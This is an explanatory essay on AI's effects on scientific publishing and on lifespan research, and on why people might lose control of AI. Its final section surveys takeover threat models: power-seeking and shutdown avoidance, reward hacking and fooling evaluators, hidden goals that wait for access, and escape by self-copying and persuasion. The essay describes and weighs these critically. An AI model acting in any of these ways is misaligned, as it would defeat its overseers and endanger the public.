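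Publishing is under similar strain. Monthly submissions to arXiv, the main server for physics, mathematics and computer science papers not yet peer reviewed, roughly doubled in two years to reach 40,363 in September 2026. They grew about 41% a year, roughly ten times as fast as human research effort. From 1 October, arXiv limited each submitter to two papers a month. In its announcement, *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (2026), arXiv called the limit a stopgap and complained of more "thin papers of narrow scope". A limit per person does little when more people are submitting, and submissions rose to 42,152 in October, as Times Higher Education (2026) reported in *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap*.

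One submitter would need thirty years to post OpenAI's 722 manuscripts under that rule. OpenAI put them on the software site GitHub, and its *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* mentions a search for alternatives that the mathematical community would host.

AI isn't responsible for every extra paper, and many authors use it only to improve their English. Jedlička cites estimates that by September 2024 AI had helped write up to 22% of computer science papers and 9% of mathematics papers. But the number of papers has become a worse measure of how much science is being done, because a paper now takes much less effort to write.

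### Whether AI narrows the questions scientists ask

In the largest study of whether AI narrows science, *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus*, Hao and colleagues (2026) used a language model to identify research that relied on AI among 41.3 million natural science papers. Scientists who used AI published three times as many papers as those who didn't and received nearly five times as many citations. But AI research covered a range of topics about 5% smaller, and scientists working on related questions engaged with each other 22% less.

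A likely reason is that AI works best where there are plenty of data, so scientists who use it gather around the same well-measured problems. Each scientist benefits, but questions with little data get less attention. The study can't prove this, because ambitious scientists may have taken up AI first and chosen popular topics anyway. A 5% reduction is also small beside a threefold difference in output. Most of the papers used specialised programs that predated chatbots and couldn't read outside their own field.

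Chatbots may have the opposite effect. *Scientific production in the era of large language models* (Kusumegi et al., 2025) found that scientists who wrote with them cited more varied literature, including more books and more recent work. Both findings could be true, because a scientist can read more widely while still choosing the same kind of problem as everyone else.

OpenAI's 372 problems came from most broad areas of mathematics, so a general model need not concentrate on one part of a field. But people had already posed all of them. According to King, building a machine that can invent concepts its designers never gave it is still an unsolved challenge. Until AI does this routinely, the range of questions depends mostly on the people who pose them, and a model can exhaust a list of open problems much faster than people can write a new one.

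## Could AI lengthen human lives?

AI could lengthen lives by helping to cure diseases one at a time, slow ageing so that diseases start later, or reverse ageing so that an old body works like a younger one. The drugs AI has helped find so far treat single diseases, while the famous predictions about lifespan depend on slowing or reversing ageing.

### What each approach could add

The mortality hazard is the probability of dying in a given year. In adults it roughly doubles every eight years, a pattern that the British actuary Benjamin Gompertz described in 1825. If cures prevented a share *s* of deaths at every age, life expectancy would therefore rise by about

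8 log<sub>2</sub>(1/(1 − *s*)) years.

Cancer causes about a quarter of deaths in many rich countries, but a complete cure would add only a little over three years to life expectancy. Someone saved from cancer at 80 still has an 80-year-old's heart and brain, and usually dies of something else before long.

The table applies the doubling rule to cures, slower ageing and rejuvenation, starting from a life expectancy of 82.

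| Change | Extra years of life expectancy |
|---|---|
| Cures prevent a quarter of deaths at every age | 3 |
| Cures prevent half of deaths | 8 |
| Cures prevent 90% of deaths | 27 |
| Ageing runs a fifth slower from age 40 | 8 |
| Ageing runs at half speed from age 40 | 28 |
| One treatment at 70 restores the hazard of a 50-year-old | 16 |
| The same treatment every 20 years from age 70 | about 110 |

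These figures are rough. Cures would probably add less than the table shows, because people who get one serious disease are often frail in other ways. The last row assumes that the doubling rule would still hold in people older than anyone on record, which nobody can check. In the extreme case, people would keep the death rate of healthy 20-year-olds at every age, which is how Bostrom arrives at a life expectancy of 1,400 years.

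Slower ageing would also mean more healthy years. In *No limit to maximal lifespan in humans*, Blagosklonny (2021) argues that treating diseases one by one lets people live longer while ill, whereas slowing ageing postpones the illnesses themselves. In animals, restricted diets, genetic changes and the drug rapamycin have postponed illness and raised the maximum lifespan. *Why We Can Thrive past Seventy‐Five* mentions that silencing a single gene nearly doubled a worm's lifespan. But these worms normally live about three weeks, and an animal that evolved to live for decades may have much less room for easy improvement.

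### A doubled lifespan and escape velocity

In his 2024 essay, Amodei suggests that powerful AI could double the human lifespan to about 150. He points out that life expectancy almost doubled in the twentieth century, so another doubling in a "compressed" twenty-first century would continue the trend. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic CEO says AI will help us live longer and cure disease* quotes two further reasons: some drugs already raise rats' maximum lifespan by up to 50%, and some turtles live 200 years.

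The argument from the trend is weak. Most of the twentieth-century gain came from preventing deaths in childhood, as Amodei acknowledges, and medicine cannot repeat that gain. Under the doubling rule, raising life expectancy to 150 would require either preventing about 99.7% of deaths at every age through cures alone or slowing ageing after 40 to about a quarter of its present speed. A 50% gain, if it carried over from rats to people, would raise life expectancy only to 123. The turtles show that a vertebrate can live for two centuries, but not that medicine can make a human do so.

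Amodei adds that people who live to 150 might reach "escape velocity". In this idea, popularised by the gerontologist Aubrey de Grey, treatments add more than a year to life expectancy every year, so people who live long enough to get the first treatments also live to get better ones. *Escape Velocity* (de Grey, 2004) discusses a debate in which the biologist David Sinclair expected medicine to add only about 30% to the human lifespan. The bioethicist Leon Kass replied that modest successes in science often lead to much larger ones. De Grey agreed with Kass, although he wanted the outcome Kass feared.

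Because the annual risk of death doubles with every eight years of age, escape velocity requires death rates at each age to fall by more than 8% a year for as long as people want to keep living. Even then, people would not be immortal. If treatments exactly cancelled out ageing, each person's annual risk of death would stay constant, and their remaining life expectancy in years would be one divided by that risk. A 50-year-old with a risk of 0.3% could expect to live about 330 more years, but an 80-year-old with a risk of 4% could expect only 25. People who are already old would need rejuvenation to live much longer than that.

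Forecasts of this kind have failed before. In 2009, Kurzweil claimed that technology would be able to return him to a biological age of 40 by 2024. In 2024 he was 76, and no such treatment existed.

### The demographic objection

The best-known case against these predictions is *Implausibility of radical life extension in humans in the twenty-first century* (Olshansky et al., 2024). The researchers examined death records from 1990 to 2019 in Hong Kong, the United States and the eight countries with the longest-lived populations, including Japan, Switzerland and South Korea. They counted a gain in life expectancy of three years per decade as radical life extension, which is less than a third of escape velocity.

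Life expectancy in these places rose by an average of only six and a half years over the period, and the gains slowed. According to a summary of the paper, only South Korea and Hong Kong had large gains, and those were temporary. The abstract, reproduced in Farrelly's *Nature Aging Analysis on Radical Life Extension* (2024), concludes that at most 15% of women and 5% of men are likely to reach 100. *Life expectancy may be reaching upper limits* (Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, 2024) reports that the maximum lifespan did not change.

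Life expectancy gains have slowed partly because preventing a death in old age adds fewer years than preventing one in infancy. A baby saved from an infection gains about 80 years, whereas a person saved from a heart attack at 85 gains perhaps seven. Saving one baby in a hundred therefore adds about 0.8 years to life expectancy, while saving one 85-year-old in a hundred adds less than 0.1. Once a country has prevented most early deaths, only the small gains remain. Olshansky told TIME (2024) that he and his co-authors predicted the slowdown in 1990.

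The usual reply is that the data come from a world without treatments for ageing. Fight Aging!'s *Progress Isn't Fast Enough* argues that betting against radical life extension this century "seems foolish", because the first serious attempts to treat ageing have barely reached the clinic. The paper that analysed the data allows for this possibility, calling radical life extension implausible "unless the processes of biological aging can be markedly slowed". Amodei expects AI to help do that.

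The two sides disagree less than their headlines suggest. The demographic data are strong evidence against reaching 150 by curing diseases or by continuing past trends. Death rates in these populations fell by roughly 2% a year, about a quarter of the rate needed for escape velocity. But the data provide almost no evidence about whether a drug that slows ageing is possible. Fight Aging! doesn't show that either, because evidence that a new industry will succeed has to come from trials rather than from its efforts.

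### Drugs that AI helped to find

Rentosertib, developed by Insilico Medicine, comes closest to being a drug discovered by AI. It treats idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a fatal scarring of the lungs that mostly affects older people. Insilico used AI to choose a target, the protein TNIK, and then to design a molecule that blocks it. *TechBio 3.0 closes the drug discovery loop* reports that the company had a candidate ready for preclinical testing after about 18 months, instead of the usual three to five years.

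In the phase 2a trial described in *A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis*, Xu, Ren and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 71 patients to one of three doses or a placebo for 12 weeks. They measured forced vital capacity, the amount of air a patient can breathe out after breathing in fully. On average, it rose by 98.4 ml in the 18 patients on the highest dose and fell by 20.3 ml in the 17 on placebo.

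A change of about 80 ml is enough to matter to a patient, so the result is promising, but it is also very uncertain. The two groups differed by 119 ml, and combining the margins of error that Xu and colleagues give for each group produces a 95% range of about −10 to 250 ml, so chance could still explain the difference. AJMC's *AI-Derived Therapy for IPF Shows Potential in Phase 2a Trial* (2025) adds that seven patients on the highest dose had serious adverse events, compared with three on placebo. These numbers are too small to show whether the drug was responsible.

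Insilico Medicine (2026) announced on 9 September that it had treated the first patient in a phase 3 trial. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* (2026), the plan is to enrol about 320 patients at 47 centres in China, with a year of treatment and main results expected in October 2029. The phase 2a trial ended in June 2024, so 27 months passed between the trials, longer than AI took to find the target and the molecule.

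Zasocitinib, a pill for psoriasis, is closer to approval. In two large trials, about 70% of patients had clear or almost clear skin after 16 weeks, compared with 11% to 13% on placebo. It also completely cleared the skin of 35% of patients, compared with 14% for Sotyktu, a drug that blocks the same protein. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) should decide in mid-March 2027, according to pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026).

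Whether AI discovered zasocitinib is disputed, even among the companies involved. Nimbus found the molecule by combining machine learning with physics simulations of more than 13,000 compounds. In an interview with Dermatology Times, a vice president of Takeda, which bought the drug, credited AI with greatly increasing the number of compounds that researchers could design and screen. But according to AIAIAI.FYI, Nimbus's head of research would not himself call a compound that dates from 2020 the "first AI-approved drug". He seems right, and his reluctance carries some weight because he had more to gain from the label than most people. Zasocitinib is good evidence that computation helps to design molecules, but because its target was already known, it is poor evidence that AI can work out what causes a disease.

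As of October 2026, the FDA had not fully approved any drug that AI discovered or designed. *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?* (Bilodeau, 2026) describes several candidates that failed, including Verge Genomics' VRG50635 for the nerve disease ALS. It also notes that AI drugs have done better than others in phase 1, which mainly tests safety, but lose that advantage in phase 2, which tests whether a drug seems to work. *Insilico’s AI-designed drug shows an early aging signal in lung disease patients* (The Rundown, 2026) cites a small 2024 analysis by Jayatunga and colleagues that put their phase 2 success rate at about 40%, close to the historical average.

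The phase 2 success rate matters more than the phase 1 rate. By the FDA's figures, about 70% of drugs pass phase 1, 33% pass phase 2 and 25% to 30% pass phase 3, so roughly 6% pass all three. Raising the phase 1 rate to 90% would increase that to 8%, while doubling the phase 2 rate would increase it to nearly 13%. Drugs often fail in phase 2 because researchers were wrong about the disease, and a better-made molecule doesn't correct that mistake.

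This record isn't enough to determine what current AI can do, though. Rentosertib and zasocitinib both date from around 2020, before ChatGPT, and no molecule designed by a 2026 model could have finished phase 3 yet. Approved drugs will always reflect the abilities of models that are several years old.

### Making old cells young

The most direct attempt to reverse ageing is cellular reprogramming. In 2006, Shinya Yamanaka showed that four genes can turn an adult cell back into a stem cell. A body can't survive if its cells lose their specialized functions, so researchers now try partial reprogramming. They switch the genes on briefly, hoping that a nerve cell, for example, becomes younger but remains a nerve cell.

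ER-100, from Life Biosciences, is the first such treatment that doctors have tried in people. Sinclair's laboratory left out the gene most closely tied to cancer and used the other three, which restored vision in mice and then in nonhuman primates (Griffin, *Dr. Sinclair, ER-100, SL-100, and Longevity for Bean*, 2026). In April 2026, a man in his early 70s with advanced glaucoma, a disease that destroys the optic nerve, received an early injection in his left eye (National Geographic, *Are We on the Brink of Ending Aging?*, 2026).

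The first results came in October. Park (2026), in *Eye Cells May Have Been Rejuvenated for the First Time in People*, reports that the treatment appeared safe in three patients and that two showed early signs of better vision. All three received the lowest dose, according to The Biotech Times' *Life Biosciences reports Phase 1 ER-100 data in glaucoma* (2026). Scores on visual field tests vary from day to day, and patients may try harder after a new treatment, so improvement in two people is weak evidence. The safety result is also provisional, since a tumour could take years to appear.

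AI played no evident part in this research. Yamanaka found the genes by laboratory screening, and Sinclair's team chose the three by reasoning about cancer and testing them in animals. AI may matter more for the next generation of treatments. In August 2025, OpenAI and the longevity company Retro Biosciences announced that they had used a small model trained on proteins to redesign two of the four that Yamanaka's genes produce. In laboratory dishes, cells with the new versions produced more than 50 times as much of certain stem-cell markers as cells with the natural ones. The new versions could make reprogramming far more efficient, but dish experiments can't establish whether they would be safe in a person, and stronger reprogramming also makes it easier to go too far.

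Rejuvenating a whole body would be much harder than rejuvenating an eye, which is small, nearly closed off and easy to inject. *Self‐Giving and Reflections on Life Extension*, whose authors include a cancer biologist, doubts that anyone could strike the right balance across all adult cells. The bottleneck argument also applies to the body, since rejuvenating the heart and most other organs might not be enough if the brain stayed old.

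### Why ageing trials take years

The surest way to test a treatment for ageing is to give it to half of a large group and see who lives longer. Suppose it reduces the mortality hazard to a fraction *h* of its usual value. For an 80% chance of detecting this by the usual statistical standard, researchers have to wait until the two halves together have had about

31.4/(ln *h*)<sup>2</sup> deaths.

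With 10,000 people aged 70, the wait would be roughly as follows.

| Cut in the hazard | Deaths needed | Length of the trial |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2,800 | 12 years |
| 20% | 630 | nearly 4 years |
| 50% | 65 | 6 months |

This supports Amodei's view that better drugs would make trials quicker, but a drug that slows ageing would lower the hazard only gradually. If 70-year-olds began to age at half speed, their hazard would be 4% below normal after one year, 16% after four and 35% after ten. Even a very effective drug would therefore show little benefit at first. Rejuvenation would be easier to test, because a treatment that gave 70-year-olds the hazard of 50-year-olds would cut it by more than 80% at once.

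Researchers can shorten trials by counting illnesses as well as deaths. The long-planned TAME trial of metformin, a cheap diabetes drug, would follow about 3,000 people aged 65 to 79 for six years and record when they first develop a major age-related disease. Testing one drug would still take six years, so an AI that can propose a thousand candidates would have to choose carefully which ones to test.

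### What a measure of biological age can replace

A reliable measure of how fast someone is ageing would shorten the wait more than anything else, and Amodei thinks it may be the most important thing the field lacks. Several "ageing clocks" already exist, typically statistical models that estimate a person's age from proteins in the blood or chemical marks on DNA. People whose estimated age is higher than their real age tend to die sooner.

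Insilico applied six ageing clocks to blood samples from 42 people in the rentosertib trial. According to The Rundown, patients on the highest dose looked 2.7 to 3.5 years younger on four of the clocks after four weeks. But one protein involved in scarring influences all six clocks, so they may have been detecting healthier lungs rather than slower ageing. The effect was weaker by week 12, and only 21 of 54 comparisons met the study's statistical threshold. The clocks also agreed most closely at a different dose from the one that helped the lungs most.

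A clock that predicts death very accurately might still fail as a test of treatments. Grey hair also predicts death, but dyeing it doesn't prolong life. In the 1980s, doctors gave heart-attack survivors drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats, because patients with such heartbeats were more likely to die. The drugs did suppress them, but when researchers ran a proper trial, more patients died on the drugs than on placebo.

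Regulators let drug trials measure blood pressure instead of strokes because many long trials have shown that lowering blood pressure prevents strokes. An ageing clock would need similar evidence, so a few long trials have to come before the short ones that rely on it. AI could find better clocks in existing health records, but records alone can't show that lowering a clock's reading lengthens life. AI also adds a risk of its own, because a system that searches millions of molecules for the one that lowers the reading most will tend to pick molecules that exploit flaws in the clock, just as AI agents exploit flaws in crude simulations to score well.

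For now, aging clocks can help researchers choose doses and drop hopeless drug candidates early, but they can't replace evidence that people live longer or stay healthy.

### Which steps AI could shorten

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a June 2026 essay, Amodei writes that a drug typically takes seven to eight years to pass through the American or European regulatory process. He thinks AI could soon replace some of the slow steps. It might predict how a drug moves through the body, which doses to try and whether the drug is toxic, which would reduce the need for animal tests. It might also build "synthetic control arms", in which data from earlier patients replace some of the placebo group, and help develop surrogate endpoints, such as ageing clocks. He wants regulators to decide now what evidence would persuade them to accept each method.

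Setting a standard early seems sensible, since it commits nobody to lowering it. But these methods would save very different amounts of time in a trial of ageing. Better predictions of dose and toxicity could save months or even years before the main trial. Synthetic controls would make recruitment easier, but researchers would still have to wait for the treated patients to age. Only surrogate endpoints would shorten the follow-up, and they have the least evidence behind them.

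Younger people are more likely to live long enough to benefit from new treatments. If discovery takes 18 months, as it did for rentosertib, and approval takes another seven or eight years, a treatment that researchers start work on today would arrive in about 2036. An 80-year-old in a rich country can expect to live about ten more years, so many would die before it arrived, and the rest would need it to work almost immediately. A 40-year-old can expect to live more than 40 more years, long enough for four rounds of treatments, each building on what doctors learned from the last.

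## Why might people lose control of AI systems?

People can lose control of an AI system only if three conditions are met, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which more than a hundred experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio wrote for governments. First, the system must have abilities that could defeat human control, such as making long plans, deceiving people and copying itself to new computers. Second, it must tend to use those abilities in that way. Third, people must give it the opportunity by deploying it where it can reach important systems and has permission to change them. An agent that runs a company's cloud servers has far more opportunity than a chatbot that answers questions about train times.

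Bengio and his co-authors use "loss of control" only for cases in which regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. An agent that deletes the wrong files doesn't qualify if someone can stop it and restore the files. In February 2026 they judged that existing systems weren't capable enough to cause a loss of control, partly because agents lost track of long tasks. Agents have since become much better at long tasks, so that reason is now weaker.

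### Takeover and gradual disempowerment

People could lose control of AI systems suddenly or slowly. In a sudden takeover, AI systems evade or disable their human supervisors. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes a slower process, in which people hand over work and decisions to machines that do them better and more cheaply, until human choices have little effect. Unlike a takeover, this could happen even if every system did exactly what its user asked.

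*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) uses "loss of control" for both and adds that people might deliberately release highly autonomous systems. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that people can lose control without any AI gaining it. This could happen, for example, if AI-driven cyberattacks and market crashes left governments unable to govern.

Losing control is also different from extinction, because people could permanently lose their influence yet remain alive and even prosperous. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out that an argument that humanity would go extinct must also explain why scattered populations could not survive or adapt.

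### Carlsmith's six claims

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), Carlsmith, a philosopher then at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, gave the most careful version of the takeover argument. He split it into six claims about the years up to 2070 and gave each a probability, assuming the earlier claims were true.

| Claim | Probability |
|---|---|
| Developers can affordably build AI that is highly capable, makes plans, and understands what power over people would allow it to do | 65% |
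| They have strong incentives to build and use it | 80% |
| Building such AI so that it never seeks power in unintended ways is much harder than building AI that does but still looks attractive to use | 40% |
| Some systems in use seek power in unintended ways and cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

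Multiplying the six probabilities gives about 5%. By May 2022 Carlsmith had raised his total to more than 10%. The total is sensitive to the individual estimates. Giving every claim a probability of 90% results in a total of 53%, while giving every claim 50% results in a total below 2%.

The first two claims seem much more likely to be true now than they did in 2021, because companies are already building planning agents that outperform leading experts at some kinds of research. Treating both as certain would double Carlsmith's original estimate to 10%, even if his view of how such AI would behave stayed the same.

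### Whether developers will build planning agents

Carlsmith uses "planning" to mean choosing actions that lead to particular outcomes, based on a model of the world. A system that only behaves as if it does this also counts, and it need not be conscious. The Go program AlphaGo plans, but it models only the board, so it can't represent what would happen if someone turned it off.

The usual objection is that developers don't need AI systems that make long-term plans. Translating a contract or classifying a protein requires no such plan, and many specialised programs could together automate most of the economy. The danger of planning agents also gives developers a reason to choose something simpler. Carlsmith took this objection seriously but still expected planning agents, because many valuable tasks benefit from planning, training an agent may be the most efficient way to get other abilities,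 and planning may emerge in sophisticated systems whether or not developers intend it.

He has mostly turned out to be right, since agents are now among the main products of the leading AI companies. The objection is still useful as advice, because companies can choose narrow tools for the most sensitive work.

### Goals that nobody intended

Training can go wrong even when developers know what they want. They can reward the wrong thing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which human feedback made AI systems better at convincing evaluators that their answers were correct, but no better at giving correct answers. Developers can also reward the right thing in too narrow a range of situations. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent still went to the old location.

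AI systems are hard to control because training selects for behaviour, and different goals can produce the same behaviour. Suppose a developer rewards a model whenever its code passes a set of tests. The model might learn to aim for working software, passed tests or a high score from whoever is marking. These goals lead to different behaviour only when the tests are faulty, which may not happen until customers are using the model.

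The coin agent knew nothing about the world, so it may be a poor guide to modern models, which have read much of what people have written and usually understand what a request means. An AI that understands medicine also understands that a cure for cancer shouldn't kill the patients. But understanding what people want doesn't guarantee acting on it, as con artists show. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) argue in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that a system could recognise what its designers want and still pursue what they rewarded.

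The reply shows only that the failure is possible. Understanding does help, because training can more easily reinforce an idea the model already has than one it lacks. But greater ability also helps a model find behaviour that training rewards by mistake, and early evidence in the safety report suggests that more capable systems do this more. Nobody knows which effect will be stronger in systems well beyond human level.

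### Why different goals might lead to the same behaviour

Instrumental convergence is the thesis that agents with very different final goals have reason to seek the same means. An AI that designs batteries and one that manages a hospital could both do more with extra computers and money, and neither could finish its work if someone shut it down. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro set out the idea in 2008, and Bostrom developed it. On this view, an AI could be dangerous without being hostile. Rendall and colleagues quote the physicist Stephen Hawking, who compared such an AI to an engineer who has nothing against ants but floods an anthill to build a hydroelectric dam.

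Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, imagined a machine that turned the whole planet into computers to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Claude has now helped to prove it without doing this. That is mildly reassuring about current systems, but Claude worked with a human and had no realistic way of seizing the planet, whereas Minsky was worried about a machine that could.

The best objection is that power can be useful without being worth the trouble. An agent with a report due on Friday gains nothing from a data centre that would take a month to seize, and it might lose everything by trying. Suppose an agent would achieve a share *p* of its goal by cooperating with people and a share *q* by successfully taking control, but nothing if the attempt failed. Taking control pays only if its chance of success is greater than

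*p*/*q*.

If an agent can achieve 90% of its goal by cooperating and all of it by taking control, it needs a better than 90% chance of success to justify trying to take control. If people would allow it only 1% of what it is pursuing, a chance of just over 1% is enough. So power-seeking becomes much more likely when a system's goals conflict sharply with what people want and the system is strong enough to have a real chance of succeeding. A system with a modest or short-term goal has little reason to try to take control.

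Carlsmith's argument requires only that enough AI systems seek power, not that all of them do. In a 2023 survey cited by Rendall and colleagues, 40% of AI researchers thought there was at least an even chance of power-seeking AI emerging by 2043. This is weak evidence about takeover, because seeking power can mean acquiring anything from a bit more computing time to an army.

### What the power-seeking theorem proves

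*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) puts part of the thesis in mathematical terms. It considers an agent that moves between a limited number of states and receives a reward in each. An optimal policy is a rule of behaviour that earns the agent the most reward possible.

A small example shows why an AI agent might avoid shutdown. The agent must choose between two doors. The left door leads to shutdown, and the right door leads to three rooms, in any of which the agent can stay forever. There are 24 ways to assign the rewards 1, 2, 3 and 4 to these four endings, and shutdown gets the highest reward in only six of them. In the other 18, an agent that maximizes its long-run average reward goes right. With 999 rooms behind the right door, shutdown would be best in only one case in a thousand.

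Turner and colleagues define the power of a state as the agent's average ability to achieve different goals from there:

power(*s*) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[*V*\*(*s*) − *R*(*s*)].

Here *R*(*s*) is the reward in the present state, and *V*\*(*s*) is the largest total reward the agent can collect from that state onwards. The discount rate γ sets how much later rewards count, and E is the average over many possible reward functions. If each reward is a random number between 0 and 1 and the agent values later rewards almost as much as immediate ones, a dead end has a power of 1/2. A state where the agent can choose between two permanent endings has a power of 2/3, and one with three has 3/4.

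They then prove that when one choice offers a copy of every option the other does, plus more, the first choice is optimal for most reward functions. Here "most" means that if you swap any reward function's rewards between states in every possible way, at least as many of the resulting functions make the first choice optimal as make the second optimal. Shutdown usually leads to no other states, so optimal agents tend to avoid it. In the video game Pac-Man, staying alive is optimal for most reward functions, including ones unrelated to the game's score.

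Even in this setting, an agent doesn't always do best by seeking power. Turner's doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), gives an example in which an agent chooses between an action that leads to a power of 3/4 and one that leads to a power of 2/3. The lower-power action is better for two thirds of goals. This can happen if the higher-power action leads to three destinations but the other reaches two of them sooner.

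The philosopher David Thorstad, who also criticised the idea of an intelligence explosion, argues in *What Power-Seeking Theorems Do Not Show* (2024) that results like these fall well short of making a case for catastrophe. An agent that would benefit from power may not pursue it, or may not pursue enough to disempower humanity. Avoiding a dead end in a maze, for example, is a very weak form of power-seeking.

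Turner and colleagues acknowledge several of the gaps. Their proof covers optimal behaviour in finite environments, whereas real systems are rarely optimal and can't observe everything. It also counts every rearrangement of rewards equally, although developers choose rewards with care. And they hadn't worked out when an agent that seeks power also takes it away from others, which is what matters most to people.

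*The Veto Variable* (2026) reports that later work extended the result beyond optimal agents to decision-makers that people can redirect towards many different goals. But it adds that Turner himself has argued that trained systems don't optimise their reward, which makes it unclear how far any theorem about rewards applies to them. Thorstad seems right that the theorem isn't enough to support the argument for expecting an AI takeover. But it does weaken the objection that self-preservation is a human instinct that writers project onto machines, because it shows that avoiding shutdown can follow from pursuing a goal well.

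### Supervising work that people can't follow

Supervisors could correct unintended goals if they noticed them in time, but they couldn't read and judge every plan that a superhuman system made.

Detecting rare failures takes an enormous number of tests. If a model passes *n* independent tests without failing, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/*n* (with 95% confidence). After 100,000 such tests, that limit is about one failure in 33,000. A model that takes 100 million actions a day could then fail 3,000 times a day, which might be acceptable for spelling mistakes but not for attempts to disable monitoring. This estimate also depends on the model behaving the same way in tests and in use, which may not be true because models can now often tell when someone is testing them.

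The best objection is that checking can be much easier than doing. A proof checker can confirm a theorem that no person understands, and a chess player can recognise checkmate without being able to force it. People can use AI systems to supervise other AI systems, and researchers are learning to inspect what happens inside them. These methods work well where success is clearly defined. They work less well for a plan to reform a health service, whose effects take years to appear. AI supervisors may also miss the same errors as the system they supervise if both have the same developer and training data. People will probably be able to check a lot of superhuman work, but not all the work they would like to use.

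### Whether AI could overpower people

Carlsmith considers the comparison between humans and chimpanzees, whose fate now depends largely on human decisions. He calls it suggestive but "far from airtight", noting that chimpanzees are much cleverer than mice but have never controlled their fate. Chimpanzees also had no say in how humans evolved, whereas people choose how to train AI.

The best objection to the fear of losing control is that intelligence alone doesn't give an AI system power. A system acting against people would need electricity, chips and places to run, and people currently maintain all of them. If it destroyed human society before robots could keep power stations and chip factories working, it would soon destroy itself. People would also have other AI systems to help them, and early, clumsy attempts to take control would warn them of the danger.

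Rendall and colleagues reply that a superintelligent system wouldn't have to fight openly. It could copy itself across the internet, persuade people to leave it running, or break into important systems to gain a bargaining position. It could also send its code to governments with little to lose, promising to help them dominate the world. People would do the physical work, so none of this would require a robot army. If many of the AI systems on the human side came from the same developer, they might have the same flaw.

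People might lose control of an AI system even if it never escapes. AI Frontiers' *Uncontained AGI Would Replace Humanity* (2025) warns that a company could publish the complete model for anyone to run, after which no one could recall it. Users could also remove its safety training. Doing this to Meta's Llama 2 cost about $200 in computing fees. The commentary compares such a system to an invasive species and calls human replacement "virtually inevitable". That goes too far, since everyone who wanted to stop the system could use the same model. Whether they would succeed depends on how much easier attack is than defence, which differs between fields. Vaccinating a whole country against a new virus takes much longer than fixing a software flaw, which a company can do in hours.

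This part of the argument depends on what a much more capable system could do that people haven't thought of. That makes it the most speculative part, but also hard to dismiss.

### Yudkowsky and Soares: disaster by default

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) argue that building superintelligence with anything like present methods would almost certainly lead to disaster. MIRI's essay *The Problem* (2024) likewise describes human extinction as "the expected outcome".

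Yudkowsky and Soares start from how developers make AI. Engineers adjust billions of numbers in a modern model until its behaviour scores well, rather than writing its goals line by line, and they can't tell from the numbers what its goals are. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this with evolution, which selected human ancestors for having surviving offspring. Our ancestors behaved accordingly in the environment they evolved in, but once people had the technology to pursue their own preferences, they behaved quite differently, for example by using contraception and calorie-free sweeteners.

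They then argue that very few of the goals a machine might end up with are best served by keeping people alive, healthy and free. A superintelligence with almost any other goal would use the land, energy and materials that people need. MIRI sees no reason to expect AI to pause near human level, where people might cope with it. Within a year, AI went from never having won a Go match against a professional to beating the best in the world.

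Finally, people get only one real attempt at keeping control. Researchers can test weak systems as often as they like, but no test can reproduce the moment when a system is first able to defeat its makers. If the control methods fail at that point, nobody will be left to correct them.

The evolution analogy is weaker than it looks. Unlike evolution, developers act with intention and can, at least to some extent, inspect a system and retrain it if its preferences turn out wrong. They can also train directly for honesty and for accepting correction, whereas evolution never selected for a desire to spread genes as such. The Go example is limited too, because a program can play millions of perfectly simulated games, which isn't possible in most of science or politics.

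The argument that there may be only a single attempt is much better. Gradual progress weakens it somewhat, since each generation of AI resembles the last and developers learn from small failures. But the first system that could take control from humans would have an option no earlier system had, so the good behaviour of earlier systems is imperfect evidence of how it would behave. This is a strong reason to avoid finding out by experiment, but it doesn't make disaster nearly certain. That would require almost every one of Carlsmith's claims to have a probability close to 100%.

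### Narayanan and Kapoor: control by ordinary means

Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect AI to spread slowly through the economy, think people can control it much as they control other powerful technologies. They distinguish intelligence from power (the ability to change the world) and say that people decide how much power to give a machine. They also doubt that superintelligence is a useful concept, because people with good tools, including AI, become more capable too.

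Narayanan and Kapoor argue that controlling AI doesn't depend on giving it perfect values. A bank limits what each employee can do, requires a second signature on large payments and audits the accounts, rather than relying on good character alone. AI users can likewise restrict permissions, monitor actions, and build in automatic cut-offs and ways to undo mistakes. Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a company wouldn't put an AI in charge of anything important until it had worked reliably on less important tasks, and that an AI that misread its instructions disastrously would fail long before then. They expect customers, courts and regulators to punish companies that neglect these precautions. Among self-driving taxi companies, for example, Cruise closed after a serious accident, while Waymo, which had a better safety record, expanded.

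Layers of protection can be very effective if they fail independently. Three safeguards that each stop 90% of failures would then let only one failure in a thousand past all three. But a system looking for a way through might defeat every layer with the same trick. Narayanan and Kapoor's requirement of a good record has a similar problem, because a system with hidden goals could behave well until it had the access it needed. They regard such deception as an engineering problem that developers can test for, which is plausible for systems only slightly better than people at hiding things.

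Their argument also relies on people being cautious, and competition can weaken that caution. Rendall and colleagues expect that a race between the United States and China will lower safety standards, because each government would fear falling behind more than it feared an accident. Customers also can't punish an AI company for how it uses its models internally, and the strongest models do much of the company's research before anyone outside sees them.

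Narayanan and Kapoor are probably right about most uses of AI, including hospitals and banks. They are less convincing about the few places where the most capable systems have broad permissions and outsiders can't see much. Yudkowsky and Soares focus almost entirely on those places.

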